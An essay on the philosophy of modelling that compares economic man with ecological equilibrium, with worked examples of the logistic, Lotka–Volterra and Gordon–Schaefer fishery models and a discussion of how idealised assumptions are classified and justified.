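# Reasoning from ideal models to the real world: economic man and ecological equilibrium

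## The two models and the step from model to world

Economists and ecologists study systems with too many parts to describe one by one, so both use models, which are simplified, usually mathematical descriptions whose consequences they can derive on paper. A model's target, as philosophers of science use the term, is the real system the modeller wants to learn about. Examples are a fish market and the fish stock that supplies it.

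Economists often assume that every buyer, worker and firm is an "economic man", or *Homo economicus*, an agent with consistent preferences who always picks the best available option. Ecologists often assume that a population is at equilibrium, at a size where births equal deaths. Real people miscalculate and change their minds, and real populations fluctuate. Yet economists use the first model to predict how a tax will affect wages, and ecologists use the second to estimate how many fish a fleet can take. The philosophical problem is what justifies drawing conclusions about real markets and fish populations from these models.

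### Economic man

The modern definition starts with a ranking of options. The agent can compare any two options, and the preferences never form a circle, so someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water also prefers tea to water. The agent then chooses, from the options that prices, income and law allow, one that ranks at least as high as all the others. Economists usually represent the ranking by assigning higher numbers to preferred options, and they call the result a utility function. Choosing the best option then means maximizing this function. The numbers represent the order of the options and need not measure pleasure.

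Selfishness is a separate assumption. A father who ranks his daughter's schooling above his own holidays, and spends accordingly, fits the definition without being selfish. The distinction matters when someone claims to have refuted economic man, because evidence that people give money to strangers counts against selfishness but not against consistent preferences. The definition does demand a good deal of ability, though, since to pick the best option an agent has to know the options and work out the consequences of each.

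Economic man goes back to an 1836 essay in which John Stuart Mill tried to define political economy, as economics was then called. In the version published in *Essays on Some Unsettled Questions of Political Economy* (1844), Mill wrote that the science treats man "solely as a being who desires to possess wealth" and who can judge the means of getting it. He allowed for two contrary motives, dislike of work and the wish to enjoy costly things now. Persky (1995), in *The Ethology of Homo Economicus*, points out that early critics were therefore unfair to accuse Mill of inventing a man obsessed only with money. Mill never used the name "economic man". Bee and Desmarais-Tremblay (2022), in *The Birth of Homo Œconomicus*, trace it to the American economist Francis Amasa Walker in 1874 and the Latin version to the French economist Claudio Jannet in 1878. On their account, the Italian economist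 Vilfredo Pareto later separated the figure from any particular motive.

### Ecological equilibrium

The idea that nature keeps itself in balance is much older than ecology. Simberloff (2014), in *The "Balance of Nature"*, starts with Herodotus, who asked how animal species kept up their numbers when some ate others. His answer was that the gods had made predators slow to breed. In 1714 William Derham wrote of a "Balance of the Animal World", probably the first use of "balance" for anything ecological. Around 1855 the naturalist Alfred Russel Wallace asked in a notebook what it could mean to say the balance is preserved when locusts devastate a region. Charles Elton, a founder of animal ecology, wrote in 1930 that the balance of nature does not exist and perhaps never had. Academic ecologists have largely dropped the phrase. Simberloff thinks this is because it means too many things to too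 many people to explain anything.

Equilibrium, the mathematical relative of that idea, has done better. Grainger, Stark and colleagues (2025), in *The Equilibrium Conundrum*, find some form of it in most ecological theory. Among the reasons they give are that many early theorists were physicists who brought their methods with them, and that a model is easiest to analyse at the point where nothing changes. Neither reason has much to do with whether animal numbers actually hold steady.

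The simplest equation of this kind, the logistic equation, describes one population of size N:

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K)

The left side is the rate at which N changes. r is the growth rate per head when there is no crowding, and K is the carrying capacity, the population size at which births and deaths balance in a given environment. Growth per head, r(1 − N/K), falls as the population becomes more crowded, an effect ecologists call density dependence. If r = 0.5 per year and K = 1,000, a population of 500 animals grows at a rate of 125 a year, a population of 900 grows at 45 a year, and a population of 1,000 does not grow. A population of 1,200 shrinks at 120 a year. So 1,000 is an equilibrium, and the population moves back toward it from either side. Zero is also an equilibrium, but an unstable one, because even ten animals released into the empty habitat will multiply.

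Pierre-François Verhulst published the logistic equation in 1838. According to *The Logistic Curve and the Census Count of 1940*, it became widely known through Raymond Pearl and Lowell Reed, who in 1920 published a fit of the curve to the United States census counts from 1790 to 1910.

A predator and its prey need two equations. Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra arrived at the same pair independently in the 1920s. With V for the number of prey and P for the number of predators, the Lotka–Volterra model is

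dV/dt = aV − bVP

dP/dt = cVP − dP

Prey alone multiply at the rate a, and predators alone die off at the rate d. The two species meet in proportion to the product VP, and these meetings kill prey and feed predators. Volterra (1928), in *Variations and Fluctuations of the Number of Individuals in Animal Species*, credits the zoologist Umberto D'Ancona with the question behind the model. D'Ancona had found in the statistics of the fish markets of Trieste, Venice and Fiume that the proportion of selachians (sharks and their relatives), which are among the most voracious fish in the Adriatic, had risen during the First World War, when fishing slackened. He asked Volterra whether mathematics could explain the change.

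### A worked case: equilibrium without stability

Put numbers into the equations, with time in years:

dV/dt = 0.5V − 0.01VP

dP/dt = 0.001VP − 0.2P

The prey population is constant when 0.01P equals 0.5, at 50 predators. The predator population is constant when 0.001V equals 0.2, at 200 prey. With 200 prey and 50 predators, the prey gain 100 animals a year by breeding and lose 100 to predators, while the predators gain ten and lose ten. This is the model's only equilibrium apart from the one with no animals.

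Now suppose a disease kills ten predators. With 200 prey and only 40 predators, the prey increase. More prey means more food, so the predators begin to increase too. Once there are more than 50 predators, the prey decline from a peak of about 276. The predators peak at about 62, when the prey have fallen back to 200. Then both decline until the prey reach a low of about 139. The prey then recover while the predators continue to starve until only 40 are left. After about 20 years, there are again 200 prey and 40 predators, and the cycle repeats.

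The system cannot work its way back to 200 and 50. To see why, consider the quantity

H = 0.001V − 0.2 ln V + 0.01P − 0.5 ln P

When H's rate of change is calculated from the two equations, the terms cancel, so H stays constant as the populations change. H reaches its minimum only at 200 prey and 50 predators. The disease raised H, and nothing in the equations can lower it again. Each disturbance therefore puts the two populations on a new closed loop around the equilibrium, where they stay until the next disturbance.

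An equilibrium is a state that a model does not leave unless disturbed. It is stable if the model tends to return to it after a disturbance. The logistic population has a stable equilibrium at K. Ecologists call the equilibrium of 50 predators and 200 prey neutral, because after a disturbance the system neither returns to it nor moves further and further away.

The difference does not show up in long-run averages. Volterra proved that over a complete cycle the average numbers equal the equilibrium numbers, whatever the starting point. In the proof, dividing the prey equation by V turns the left side into the rate of change of ln V, which adds up to zero over a full cycle. So 0.5 − 0.01P must average zero, and P must average 50. The same step with the predator equation gives an average of 200 prey. Someone who counted both species for a century and took the means would get very nearly 200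 prey and 50 predators, although the populations were never at those two numbers at the same time.

Counts in field data always fluctuate, so ecologists need a looser definition of equilibrium. Grainger and colleagues count a population as being at equilibrium when its mean and variance stay constant over time, and they include sustained cycles. The cycling predators and prey are at equilibrium by this definition, but not by the stricter one, which requires a point where nothing changes. Ecologists who use different definitions can therefore agree on every count and still disagree about whether a population is at equilibrium.

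### Omissions and falsehoods

A modeller abstracts by leaving out features of the target without saying anything false about it, and idealises by deliberately making false assumptions about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* describes this as one of several ways to draw the distinction. For example, an economist abstracts by ignoring shoppers' shoe sizes and idealises by assuming that shoppers never miscalculate. Volterra idealised openly. He let the number of animals vary continuously, which allows fractions of an animal, assumed that births occur at every moment rather than in a breeding season, and treated all members of a species as alike in age and size.

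Some cases are hard to classify as either omissions or idealisations. The Lotka–Volterra equations omit the weather, but they also determine next year's populations entirely from this year's. If read literally, they therefore imply that the weather makes no difference, which is false. Morgan and Knuuttila (2008) observe in *Models and Modelling in Economics* that no two commentators use "idealisation" in the same way. The philosopher Uskali Mäki, for example, treats both omissions and idealisations as techniques for isolating a few factors from the rest.

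### The inference from model to target

The reasoning that needs a justification has a simple form:

- In the model, a result R holds.
- So in the target, something like R holds.

Mill wrote that when an economist has shown that a labourer could get higher wages by acting in a certain way, the economist concludes as a matter of course that labourers will act that way. Volterra made the same step from model to world. He derived from his equations that, within limits, catching both species in proportion to their numbers raises the average number of prey and lowers that of predators, and he took this to explain what D'Ancona had seen in the Adriatic markets.

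Within the model, such results are as secure as any mathematics, but a proof establishes only that R holds if the assumptions hold. Some of the assumptions are idealisations that do not hold in the target. From "if A, then R" and "not A", neither R nor its denial follows, and rechecking the algebra does not change this. Mill said that the conclusions of political economy, like those of geometry, are true only "in the abstract", and that they carry over to actual cases with "proper allowances" for other causes. That seems right but incomplete, because the deduction does not supply the allowances. Making them requires knowing which other causes are at work and how strongly, and that knowledge has to come from outside the model.

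It is not enough for a model's assumptions to be nearly true, because a slight change in one assumption can barely alter one result and overturn another. Suppose, in the worked case, that the prey have a carrying capacity of 10,000, fifty times their equilibrium number, so that the term 0.5V becomes 0.5V(1 − V/10,000). At equilibrium there are still 200 prey, and the number of predators falls by only two per cent, to 49. But the equilibrium is now stable. A small disturbance loses half its size in about 140 years, and the cycles eventually die out instead of continuing indefinitely.

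The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on models describes Ronald Laymon's condition under which a nearly true model is good enough. As a system's properties get closer to the ideal, its behaviour must also get closer to the ideal behaviour. This condition holds in some cases but fails for the long-run behaviour of these predators and prey, which nobody could have known from the size of the change alone.

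Biologists at the time saw that the question was open. In 1934, eight years after Volterra published his derivation, Gause remarked in *Experimental Demonstration of Volterra's Periodic Oscillations in the Numbers of Animals* that Lotka and Volterra had reached their cycles from "purely theoretical considerations", and he knew of no experiment that had tested them directly.

### Parts and wholes

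Economic man idealises the parts of a system, the people and firms in a market, whereas ecological equilibrium idealises the state of a whole system. Ecological equilibrium is therefore closer to market equilibrium, in which buyers want to buy exactly as much at the going price as sellers want to sell. Economic man is closer to ecology's optimally foraging animal, which ecologists assume feeds in the most rewarding way available to it.

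| | Economics | Ecology |
|---|---|---|
| Idealised part | Economic man | Optimally foraging animal |
| Idealised state of the whole | Market equilibrium | Population equilibrium |

The rows of the table are independent, since a market of muddled traders can settle at a price and a market of perfectly rational traders may not have settled yet. In ecology the upper row often has no role. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ecology* notes that most ecological models and experiments deal with groups, and where individuals appear they are usually averages, much like one another. The sharks in Volterra's model have an appetite and a death rate but make no choices. The table also leaves out that people can learn economics and act on it, a feedback that Morgan and Knuuttila think sets economics apart from the natural sciences.

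Economists and ecologists therefore have different steps to justify. An economist who starts from economic man must first get from the single agent to the market, where individual mistakes may cancel out or add up, and then from the model market to a real one. An ecologist who starts from population equilibrium is already describing a whole population, but must show that the real population is near its balance point, because the logistic equation implies only that such a point exists at K.

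## Deriving a prediction and sorting its assumptions

The standard economic model of a fishery combines economic man with ecological equilibrium. The fish stock grows logistically toward a balance point, and boat owners join the fishery as long as fishing pays. The model is named after the Canadian economist H. Scott Gordon and the American biologist Milner Schaefer, and economists usually date it to 1954. In *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource*, Gordon (1954) argued that most of what people call depletion or overexploitation of fish happens because the sea yields no rent, meaning income beyond what it costs to keep people fishing.

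Gordon had seen the problem firsthand. In 1951 he surveyed the fishing industry of Prince Edward Island, where lobster landings had not risen for years although the numbers of traps and fishermen had grown substantially. His 1954 article, however, does not include logistic growth. Parent, Mouysset and colleagues (2024), in *Building Integrated Models in Environmental and Natural Resource Economics*, show from the two men's papers and letters that Schaefer added it three years later.

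### Three outcomes

Write N for the stock in tonnes and E for the number of boats. With a growth rate r of 0.4 a year and a carrying capacity K of 1,000 tonnes, the stock changes at the rate

dN/dt = 0.4N(1 − N/1,000) − 0.01EN

The last term is the catch, so each boat takes fish at a rate of one per cent of the stock a year. A tonne of fish sells for $1,000. A boat costs $2,000 a year, which includes what its owner could have earned in other work.

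If the fleet stays the same size, the stock stops changing when growth equals catch. Setting dN/dt to zero and dividing by N gives 0.4(1 − N/1,000) = 0.01E, or

N = 1,000 − 25E

Each additional boat therefore lowers the equilibrium stock by 25 tonnes, and 40 boats would reduce it to zero. Putting this stock into the catch term gives a yearly catch of 10E − 0.25E² tonnes. Multiplying by the price and subtracting the cost of the boats gives a yearly profit, in dollars, of 8,000E − 250E².

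The catch is largest at 20 boats. Ecologists call this catch the maximum sustainable yield, because the fleet can take it every year without shrinking the stock. Profit is largest at 16 boats. If anyone may fish, new boats arrive until profit falls to zero, at 32 boats. Economists call this outcome open access.

| | Boats | Stock (tonnes) | Catch (tonnes a year) | Profit (a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
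| Greatest profit | 16 | 600 | 96 | $64,000 |
| Maximum sustainable yield | 20 | 500 | 100 | $60,000 |
| Open access | 32 | 200 | 64 | $0 |

Under open access, the fleet is twice the size of the most profitable fleet and catches a third less fish, even though no owner in the model has miscalculated. With 16 boats, each owner makes $4,000 a year. If a seventeenth boat joins, the stock eventually falls to 575 tonnes and each owner makes $3,750. The newcomer is $3,750 better off, and the other 16 have together lost $4,000. The newcomer joins because it counts only its own gain, whereas a single owner of the whole fleet would also count the loss and keep the boat in harbour.

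The calculation for the open-access stock is shorter. A boat earns $10 a year for every tonne in the sea, so it breaks even at 200 tonnes. This calculation doesn't use r, K or the logistic curve, which determine how many boats it takes to bring the stock down to 200 tonnes and how much those boats catch.

Gordon's original equations show how much this matters. In them, the equilibrium stock falls in a straight line as the catch rises. His version agrees with Schaefer's at 20 boats if each tonne of yearly catch lowers the stock by five tonnes. The catch is then 10E/(1 + 0.05E), which keeps rising as boats are added. Open access again leaves 200 tonnes in the sea and no profit, but now there are 80 boats, and they land 160 tonnes a year instead of 64. Free entry therefore destroys the profit in both versions but reduces the catch only in Schaefer's.

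### The assumptions in the derivation

The derivation uses more assumptions than the two equations suggest. Those about the fish are:

- Growth depends only on the total weight of the stock, and not on the ages of the fish, the season or other species.
- It follows the logistic curve, with the same r and K every year.
- No fish enter the area from elsewhere or leave it.
- The stock reaches its new equilibrium as soon as the number of boats changes.

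Those about catching and selling are:

- A boat takes the same share of the stock however many other boats there are and however scarce the fish.
- The number of boats can be a fraction.
- The price of fish and the cost of a boat do not depend on the size of the catch or of the fleet.

Those about the owners are:

- They are identical in skill and costs.
- Each knows what fishing would earn and cares only about that profit.
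- Owners enter or leave at once, and at no expense, when fishing becomes better or worse than other work.
- Anyone may enter, and the owners make no agreements to limit fishing.
- For the most profitable fleet, a dollar in ten years is worth as much as a dollar today.

The maximum sustainable yield does not depend on any assumption in the last group, since it would be the same if robots did the fishing. Evidence that boat owners are poor calculators is therefore irrelevant to the figure of 100 tonnes, though it may well be relevant to the figure of 32 boats.

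### Musgrave's three kinds

Every assumption on the list is false of some fishery, and most are probably false of all of them. How far this counts against the model depends on why the modeller made each assumption. In *‘Unreal Assumptions’ in Economic Theory*, Musgrave (1981) replied to Milton Friedman's defence of unrealistic assumptions by distinguishing three kinds of assumption. A negligibility assumption states that some factor has a negligible effect on the phenomenon under study. A domain assumption specifies where the theory applies. A heuristic assumption simplifies the development of the theory, and the theorist means to correct it later.

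The wording of an assumption does not show which kind it is. Caamaño Alegre (2020), in *Controversies on the Empirical Significance of Auxiliary Assumptions*, repeats Musgrave's example, "assume that the budget is balanced". An economist who writes this may mean that a deficit would make no detectable difference, that the results hold only for balanced budgets, or that the analysis will account for deficits later.

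In the fishery, the assumption that all owners are identical may be negligible. We can test this by varying the owners' costs and seeing how much the result changes. Suppose that 16 owners have costs of only $1,500, while anyone else who might enter still has costs of $2,000. Entry still stops at 32 boats and 200 tonnes, because the last boat to enter has to earn $2,000 to cover its costs. But the 16 cheaper boats now make $500 each, so the fleet earns a profit of $8,000 a year. Whether an assumption is negligible therefore depends on the result. Here, the differences between owners are negligible for the stock and the catch, but not for the conclusion that profit disappears.

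The assumption that K is constant is another example. If warmer water lowers K to 800 tonnes, the open-access stock remains 200, but the maximum sustainable yield falls from 100 tonnes to 80. A fleet that kept taking 100 tonnes would eventually exhaust the stock.

Free entry without agreements is better read as a domain assumption, since any sensible economist would accept that an enforced limit of 16 boats would make a difference. The claim is that the open-access result applies where such limits are missing, and the evidence for it comes from the fishery's rules and whether owners keep them. Fishing communities that limit their own catches therefore fall outside the model and do not refute it.

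Musgrave argued that this protection also makes a theory less testable, since the more unrealistic a domain assumption is, the fewer cases there are to test the theory on. If every real fleet has some understanding among its owners, a model restricted to fleets without one applies to no real fleet.

The fixed price is plausibly a heuristic assumption. An economist can first derive the outcomes with fish at $1,000 a tonne, then let the price fall as landings grow. Here the evidence has to come from the corrected model, which somebody must build and which should fit the facts better than the original.

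An assumption can also change from one kind to another. As Caamaño Alegre recounts, Newton first treated the planets' pull on one another as too small to matter. When astronomers' observations improved, the same assumption became a first approximation that later calculations had to correct. Musgrave conjectured that in economics such changes often go unnoticed. A theorist first calls a factor negligible, then retreats under criticism to saying that the theory applies only where the factor is absent, and finally describes the assumption as a mere simplification. The retreat is hard to see because the wording of the assumption stays the same.

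### Assumptions made so that the problem can be solved

Modellers make some assumptions only because they could not get an answer without them. Hindriks (2006), in *Tractability assumptions and the Musgrave-Maki typology*, separates a first-order assumption, such as "this factor has no effect", from a second-order one that gives the reason for making it. That reason may be negligibility, or it may be tractability, which means that the assumption makes a problem solvable or easier to solve.

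The difficulty may lie in the mathematics or in the data. Hindriks (2005), in *Unobservability, tractability and the battle of assumptions*, gives an example of missing data from Robert Solow's 1957 method of measuring productivity growth. Solow needed to know what it costs firms to produce one more unit of output, which no statistical office records. Under perfect competition this cost equals the price, which anyone can observe. So he assumed perfect competition, and described having to do so as a drawback of the method.

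Measured productivity seemed to rise in booms and fall in recessions. In the 1980s Robert Hall argued that at least part of this pattern came from assuming perfect competition when firms in fact had market power. To show this, Hall had to assume that productivity grows at a constant rate apart from random deviations. Hindriks classes this as a negligibility assumption for Hall, who thought productivity shocks were unimportant as a cause of economic fluctuations. Economists who think such shocks drive the business cycle could accept the assumption, if at all, only because it makes the analysis tractable.

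The fishery model allows fractions of a boat and makes catch exactly proportional to stock. Both assumptions are there for convenience, but they need different checks. Fuller (2025), in *Tractability assumptions and derivational robustness, a match made in heaven?*, makes this point with the Lotka–Volterra model. That model allows fractions of an animal, which everyone knows how to correct by counting whole animals. It also makes each predator's catch rise in a straight line with the number of prey. There may be no exact formula that is true of any real predator, so there may be no correct formula to replace this one with, although some will fit better than others.

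When a truer version of an assumption is known, the modeller can try it. For example, the model allows fractions of a boat, so if a boat costs $2,100 a year, it predicts an open-access fleet of 31.6 boats. A real fleet would stop at 31 because a thirty-second boat would lose money, but this difference is trivial. No truer version of the catch formula is known, so the modeller can at best try several alternatives and see which results still hold. I think Fuller is right that calling something a tractability assumption explains why it is in the model but not how to check it.

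An assumption made for convenience can also remain in use after the difficulty that prompted it has gone. In 1932 the Cambridge economist Joan Robinson wrote that a manageable set of assumptions "is likely to be unreal", and hoped for better techniques. In *The Price of Virtue*, Cherrier finds that economists later came to see tractability as a merit in a model, and that simplifications meant to be temporary often became conventions. She calls these cases "tractability traps".

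The bend in Gordon's catch curve has this kind of history. His argument needed a catch that rises more and more slowly as boats are added, because there is no stable equilibrium if catch and cost are both straight lines. In a 1953 article he justified the bend by the general economic law of diminishing returns, and a year later by the effect of fishing on the stock. Parent and colleagues point out that he had the shape before the biology he finally derived it from. The biology may still be right, but this history is a reason to look for evidence of the shape that is independent of his argument.

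### One sentence, four claims

Mäki (2019), in *Puzzled by idealizations and understanding their functions*, argues that it is a mistake to treat an idealisation as a false statement about the world. An economist who sets a country's imports and exports to zero does not believe the country has no trade. The economist may be claiming that trade is negligible for the purpose, that the model applies to closed or nearly closed economies, that the assumption makes the model easier to handle, or that it belongs to an early version of the model. Any of these claims may be true, unlike the idealisation itself.

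"The stock is at equilibrium" can carry the same four claims, and each needs its own evidence.

If the equilibrium assumption is read as a claim of negligibility, it means that the gap between the actual stock and the equilibrium stock does not affect the answer. That depends on how fast the stock adjusts. Suppose 20 boats start fishing an untouched stock of 1,000 tonnes. At first they catch fish at a rate of 200 tonnes a year, twice the equilibrium catch. After five years the stock is still about 613 tonnes and the catch is 123 tonnes a year. After 15 years the catch is within three per cent of its final value. The gap is negligible for someone estimating the average catch over a century, but it matters a lot to a bank deciding on a five-year loan to the boat owners.

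If we read the sentence as a claim about the domain, the model applies only to stocks that have settled or nearly settled. The evidence that a fishery qualifies is a long record showing that its fleet has stayed roughly the same size and its stock has fluctuated around a constant mean. A newly opened fishery does not qualify, even if its fish breed quickly.

If equilibrium is a heuristic assumption, it is a starting point, and the modeller should later supply a version in which the stock takes time to adjust. Schaefer's equation already provides that version, because it gives the stock's rate of change at every stock size. Gordon's equations have no time variable, so relaxing the assumption would require replacing one of them.

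Finally, an analyst may assume equilibrium because nobody has counted the fish. At equilibrium the catch per boat is 10 − 0.25E tonnes, a straight line that the analyst can draw from records of boats and landings. The line's intercept and slope give the maximum sustainable yield, 10² ÷ (4 × 0.25), or 100 tonnes. The assumption is made for tractability, in Solow's sense, and to justify it the analyst needs to test the method on cases where the answer is known.

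The new fishery with 20 boats is such a case, and the method fails on it. The first boats caught ten tonnes a year each, and after five years each boat caught 6.1 tonnes a year. An analyst who draws a line through these two points gets a maximum sustainable yield of 129 tonnes a year, with a fleet of 26 boats. The stock cannot replace 129 tonnes a year at any size, so a fleet that kept taking that much would fish it out.

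Gordon did not say which of these claims he was making. According to Parent and colleagues, he seems to have taken it as self-evident that every level of catch has its equilibrium stock. They think he probably got the idea from the English biologist Edward Russell, who had written in 1942 that a stock can stabilise at different densities, depending mainly on the rate of capture. If so, the assumption had a biological argument behind it, but readers of the 1954 article could not have known that they were supposed to judge that argument.

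### What the model is for

Mäki also asks what an idealised model is for, since the same assumptions can serve several purposes. A minimal model isolates one cause, and the modeller claims that this cause operates in the real world. A modeller who uses the fishery model this way attributes the crowding of lobster boats off Prince Edward Island to free entry. Evidence that the fishermen stayed only because there was no other work would count against that claim.

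A how-possibly model shows only that free entry could leave fishermen poor even if all of them were competent and well informed. This means we can't infer incompetence from poverty alone, even if free entry is not the actual cause of poverty anywhere. Mäki adds a normative use, in which the ideal is a goal. The fleet of 16 boats can serve as a target, but only for people who want the greatest profit. A government more concerned with feeding people might prefer 20.

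When a model is used as a benchmark, the factors it leaves out explain why the real result differs from its prediction. Suppose an unregulated fleet of 25 boats has made a steady profit for decades, which would be $43,750 a year with the numbers above. An economist using open access as a benchmark does not expect real profits to be zero, and asks what keeps other boats away. The answer might be an informal agreement, a shortage of harbour space or the skill of the existing crews.

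The same profit would count against the model if the economist had used it to predict the size of the fleet. Mäki warns critics against judging a benchmark as though it were a minimal model. Defenders can make the opposite mistake by calling a model a benchmark only after its prediction has failed. Musgrave described much the same retreat for single assumptions. A modeller can prevent this by stating the model's purpose and classifying its important assumptions before comparing the result with data. Gordon's purpose was unsettled. He told a fishery scientist in 1954 that his equations looked "pretty impractical" but that statistical research might yet make them fit for managing fisheries. A year later he acknowledged that they still needed estimates of the unfished population and of how much a given catch reduces it. Parent and colleagues conclude that he ended up with a model for developing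 economic theory, and that Schaefer's biology made it possible again to use the model for prediction.

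## Trusting a model because it predicts or because it isolates a tendency

Nobody thinks that real boat owners know exactly what fishing would earn, or that a real fish stock settles the moment a fleet changes size. Anyone who applies Gordon and Schaefer's model to a real port therefore needs a reason to believe its results in spite of those assumptions. One possible reason is that the model predicts well. Another is that it correctly describes what one cause, such as free entry, does when nothing interferes. (The economist Robert Sugden relies on neither, and reasons from the likeness between the real world and an invented one.)

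### Friedman's leaves and billiard player

In the 1930s and 1940s economists asked businessmen how they set prices, and few of the answers resembled profit maximisation. Milton Friedman, in *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953), replied that this evidence was irrelevant. He argued that no theory has fully realistic assumptions, and that economists should judge whether they are realistic enough by comparing the theory's predictions with experience. For example, the formula for bodies falling in a vacuum works for a baseball dropped from a roof but not for a feather. The assumption of a vacuum is false in both cases, so checking whether it is true would not distinguish them.

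Friedman asked readers to imagine that each leaf on a tree seeks as much sunlight as its neighbours allow, knows the physical laws that determine how much light reaches each spot, and can move instantly to any free spot. This hypothesis correctly predicts that leaves are densest on the sunny side of the tree. Real leaves don't seek or know anything, but Friedman did not count this against the hypothesis, because he claimed only that they end up where leaves with these abilities would be.

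His other example is an expert billiard player. One can predict the player's shots quite well by assuming that he knows the equations for the paths of the balls, measures the angles by eye and calculates instantly. Friedman did not believe that players do this. He was confident in the prediction because a player who could not get roughly the same results would not be an expert. He reasoned similarly about firms, since one that strayed far from maximizing profit would probably not stay in business for long.

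Both examples work because some process brings behaviour close to the best available. Shaded leaves grow poorly, and practice turns beginners into experts. The prediction fails where the process has not had time to work. After a gardener turns a potted tree around, its leaves are densest on the dark side for a while. Similarly, the equations do not predict a beginner's shots. So before applying economic man to an untested case, an economist has to know what the corresponding process is for firms and whether it is working in that case.

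### Alchian's survivors

Armen Alchian had described such a process three years earlier, in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950). He argued that when the future is uncertain, every choice has a range of possible profits, so the advice to maximise profit does not tell a firm which choice to make. Competition still selects among firms, because those that make profits survive and other firms copy them, while those that make losses disappear, whether or not anyone planned well. Alchian imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads they have picked at random, when only one road has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road it is can predict where people will still be driving later, although none of the drivers knew which road to pick.

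This argument supports less than Friedman needed, because firms need only a positive profit to survive, not the greatest possible one. The difference is large in the fishery. Suppose that $1,200 of a boat's yearly cost of $2,000 is fuel, repairs and the owner's living expenses, and that the other $800 is extra income the owner could have earned ashore. Profit-maximising owners compare the two jobs and stop entering at 32 boats, with 200 tonnes of fish left in the sea. Now suppose that owners never consider working ashore, that newcomers keep arriving, and that boats leave only when they go bankrupt. A boat then survives as long as it earns the $1,200 a year that covers its bills. The fleet grows to 35 boats, the stock falls to 125 tonnes, and the catch falls from 64 tonnes a year to about 44.

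Selection also takes time. A boat that loses $400 a year can keep fishing for ten years if its owner has $4,000 in savings. If the price of fish rises in the fifth year, the boat may become profitable and stay in the fleet. Where prices swing every few years, a fleet will always include boats that steady prices would have driven out, and the boats that survive one swing may be badly suited to the next. Alchian's argument therefore applies much better to an old industry in stable conditions than to a new industry or one that has just had a shock.

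### Success in one use and trust in another

Brian Weatherson (2004), in *Idealisations in Economics*, accepts most of what Friedman wrote about false assumptions. He compares economic man to the simple model of a gas in which molecules never collide. Real molecules collide all the time, but the model still yields Boyle's law, which says that pressure times volume stays roughly constant if the temperature does. This success is evidence that collisions hardly affect that product, but not that they hardly affect how fast a gas spreads out of an open container, which in fact they affect a great deal.

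Friedman also argued that the success of profit-maximising models elsewhere in economics indirectly supports the hypothesis that employers discriminate less by race or religion where labour markets are more competitive. Weatherson objects that this reasoning would be good only if the successful models included the claim that people maximise. Their success would then be evidence for that claim, and so for its other consequences. But Friedman had defended the models by denying that they include it. Their success therefore shows at most that departures from maximising make little difference to, say, prices. It doesn't support the hypothesis about hiring, and each new prediction needs its own test, such as a market experiment.

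Bob McGrew, commenting on Weatherson's article, proposed a way to defend part of Friedman's inference. If economists know why an idealisation works in one market, and the same reason applies in another, they can trust it there too. He suggested that the idealisation works because prices depend on the traders who are only just willing to deal, and rational traders drive the others out of business. Weatherson agreed that the inference is better when the two phenomena are closely related. McGrew's suggestion seems right, but it means economists must explain the earlier success before they can count it as evidence about the second market. His explanation also relies on selection, which may be too slow in the second market even if it was fast enough in the first.

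The same problem can arise within a single model. Suppose a survey of an open-access fishery finds 200 tonnes of fish, exactly as the model predicted. That prediction does not depend on the growth rate or the carrying capacity, but the model's maximum sustainable yield depends on both, so the survey does not support the model's figure for that yield.

### What a cause does when nothing interferes

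Mill thought economists knew from ordinary experience that people want wealth, and he rested economics on that knowledge rather than on its record of prediction. Because people have other motives too, he held that scientists should state causal laws as tendencies. A tendency is what a cause contributes to an outcome, even when other causes mask it. For example, gravity pulls a helium balloon downwards even while the balloon rises. Similarly, a higher price for fish can tend to draw boats into a fishery even in a year when expensive fuel reduces the total number of boats.

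A tendency still has to be strong to be much use in forecasting. In *A System of Logic* (1843), Mill compared the study of human affairs to the study of tides. The moon and sun account for most of a tide, while the wind and the shape of the seabed alter it from place to place, so forecasts from general laws are mostly right. Mill thought the pursuit of wealth was a main cause of the things economists study, as the moon and sun are of tides.

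If a model is supposed to describe a tendency, some of its false assumptions work like the controls in an experiment. Mäki calls this isolation. One of his examples is the model that Johann Heinrich von Thünen published in 1826, with a single town on a uniform plain. Farmers grow heavy or perishable crops close to the town, and different kinds of farming form rings around it. No real region looks like this, but Mäki argues that the model can still be true of the one thing it isolates, the effect of distance on land use.

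Nancy Cartwright, in *Nature's Capacities and Their Measurement* (1989), holds that causes have capacities, which they carry from one setting to another. Aspirin has the capacity to relieve headaches, and keeps it even in a patient whose headache gets worse for some other reason. If free entry has a capacity to destroy profits, an economist who learns of it from a model can expect it to operate in real ports too. But Cartwright later warned that many economic models do not isolate a capacity, because their results depend on extra assumptions that economists needed to derive anything. In the fishery, for example, free entry reduces the catch only in Schaefer's version of the model, so free entry does not reduce the catch by itself.

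Economists usually attach "other things being equal" to their laws, and a critic may suspect that this protects the laws from any evidence. In *The Inexact and Separate Science of Economics* (1992), Daniel Hausman calls such laws inexact and sets conditions for believing one. It should have the general form of a law and be roughly right in most of its domain once economists have allowed for known interferences. It should become more reliable as they add specific qualifications. When it fails, they should usually be able to name what interfered.

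This makes forecasting hard, because the forecaster has to know which other causes are at work in the target, how strong they are and how they combine. Mill thought that causes mostly combine as forces do in mechanics, where each contributes what it would have contributed alone. He knew of exceptions in chemistry, since nobody could work out the properties of water by adding up those of hydrogen and oxygen. Causes may also add up for one result and not for another. In the Lotka–Volterra equations, breeding and predation add up in the prey's growth rate. But giving the prey a carrying capacity, as in the worked case, hardly moves the equilibrium yet makes the cycles die out.

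### Sagoff's test

Sagoff (2015), in *Are there general causal forces in ecology?*, turned the idea of a tendency into a two-part test. A model that represents a general force should be approximately right in most of the cases it seems to cover, and when it is wrong, it should usually lead researchers to whatever interfered. These demands are close to Hausman's, and Sagoff thinks that simple economic models meet them. For example, producers generally make more of a good when its price rises. Textbook theory also allows for an apparent counterexample from 2014, when Saudi Arabia kept up its oil production while prices fell sharply, because a large producer may accept low prices for a time to drive out competitors. Sagoff regards causes from entirely outside the theory, such as the politics behind the Arab oil embargo of 1973, as truly exceptional.

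Sagoff's example of failure is Thomas Malthus's 1798 principle that population outgrows the food supply. But food production per head rose by 12 per cent between 1990 and 2010. Sagoff thinks it is worse that the principle drew attention away from what does limit population, such as contraception, and from the wars and oppression that cause famines.

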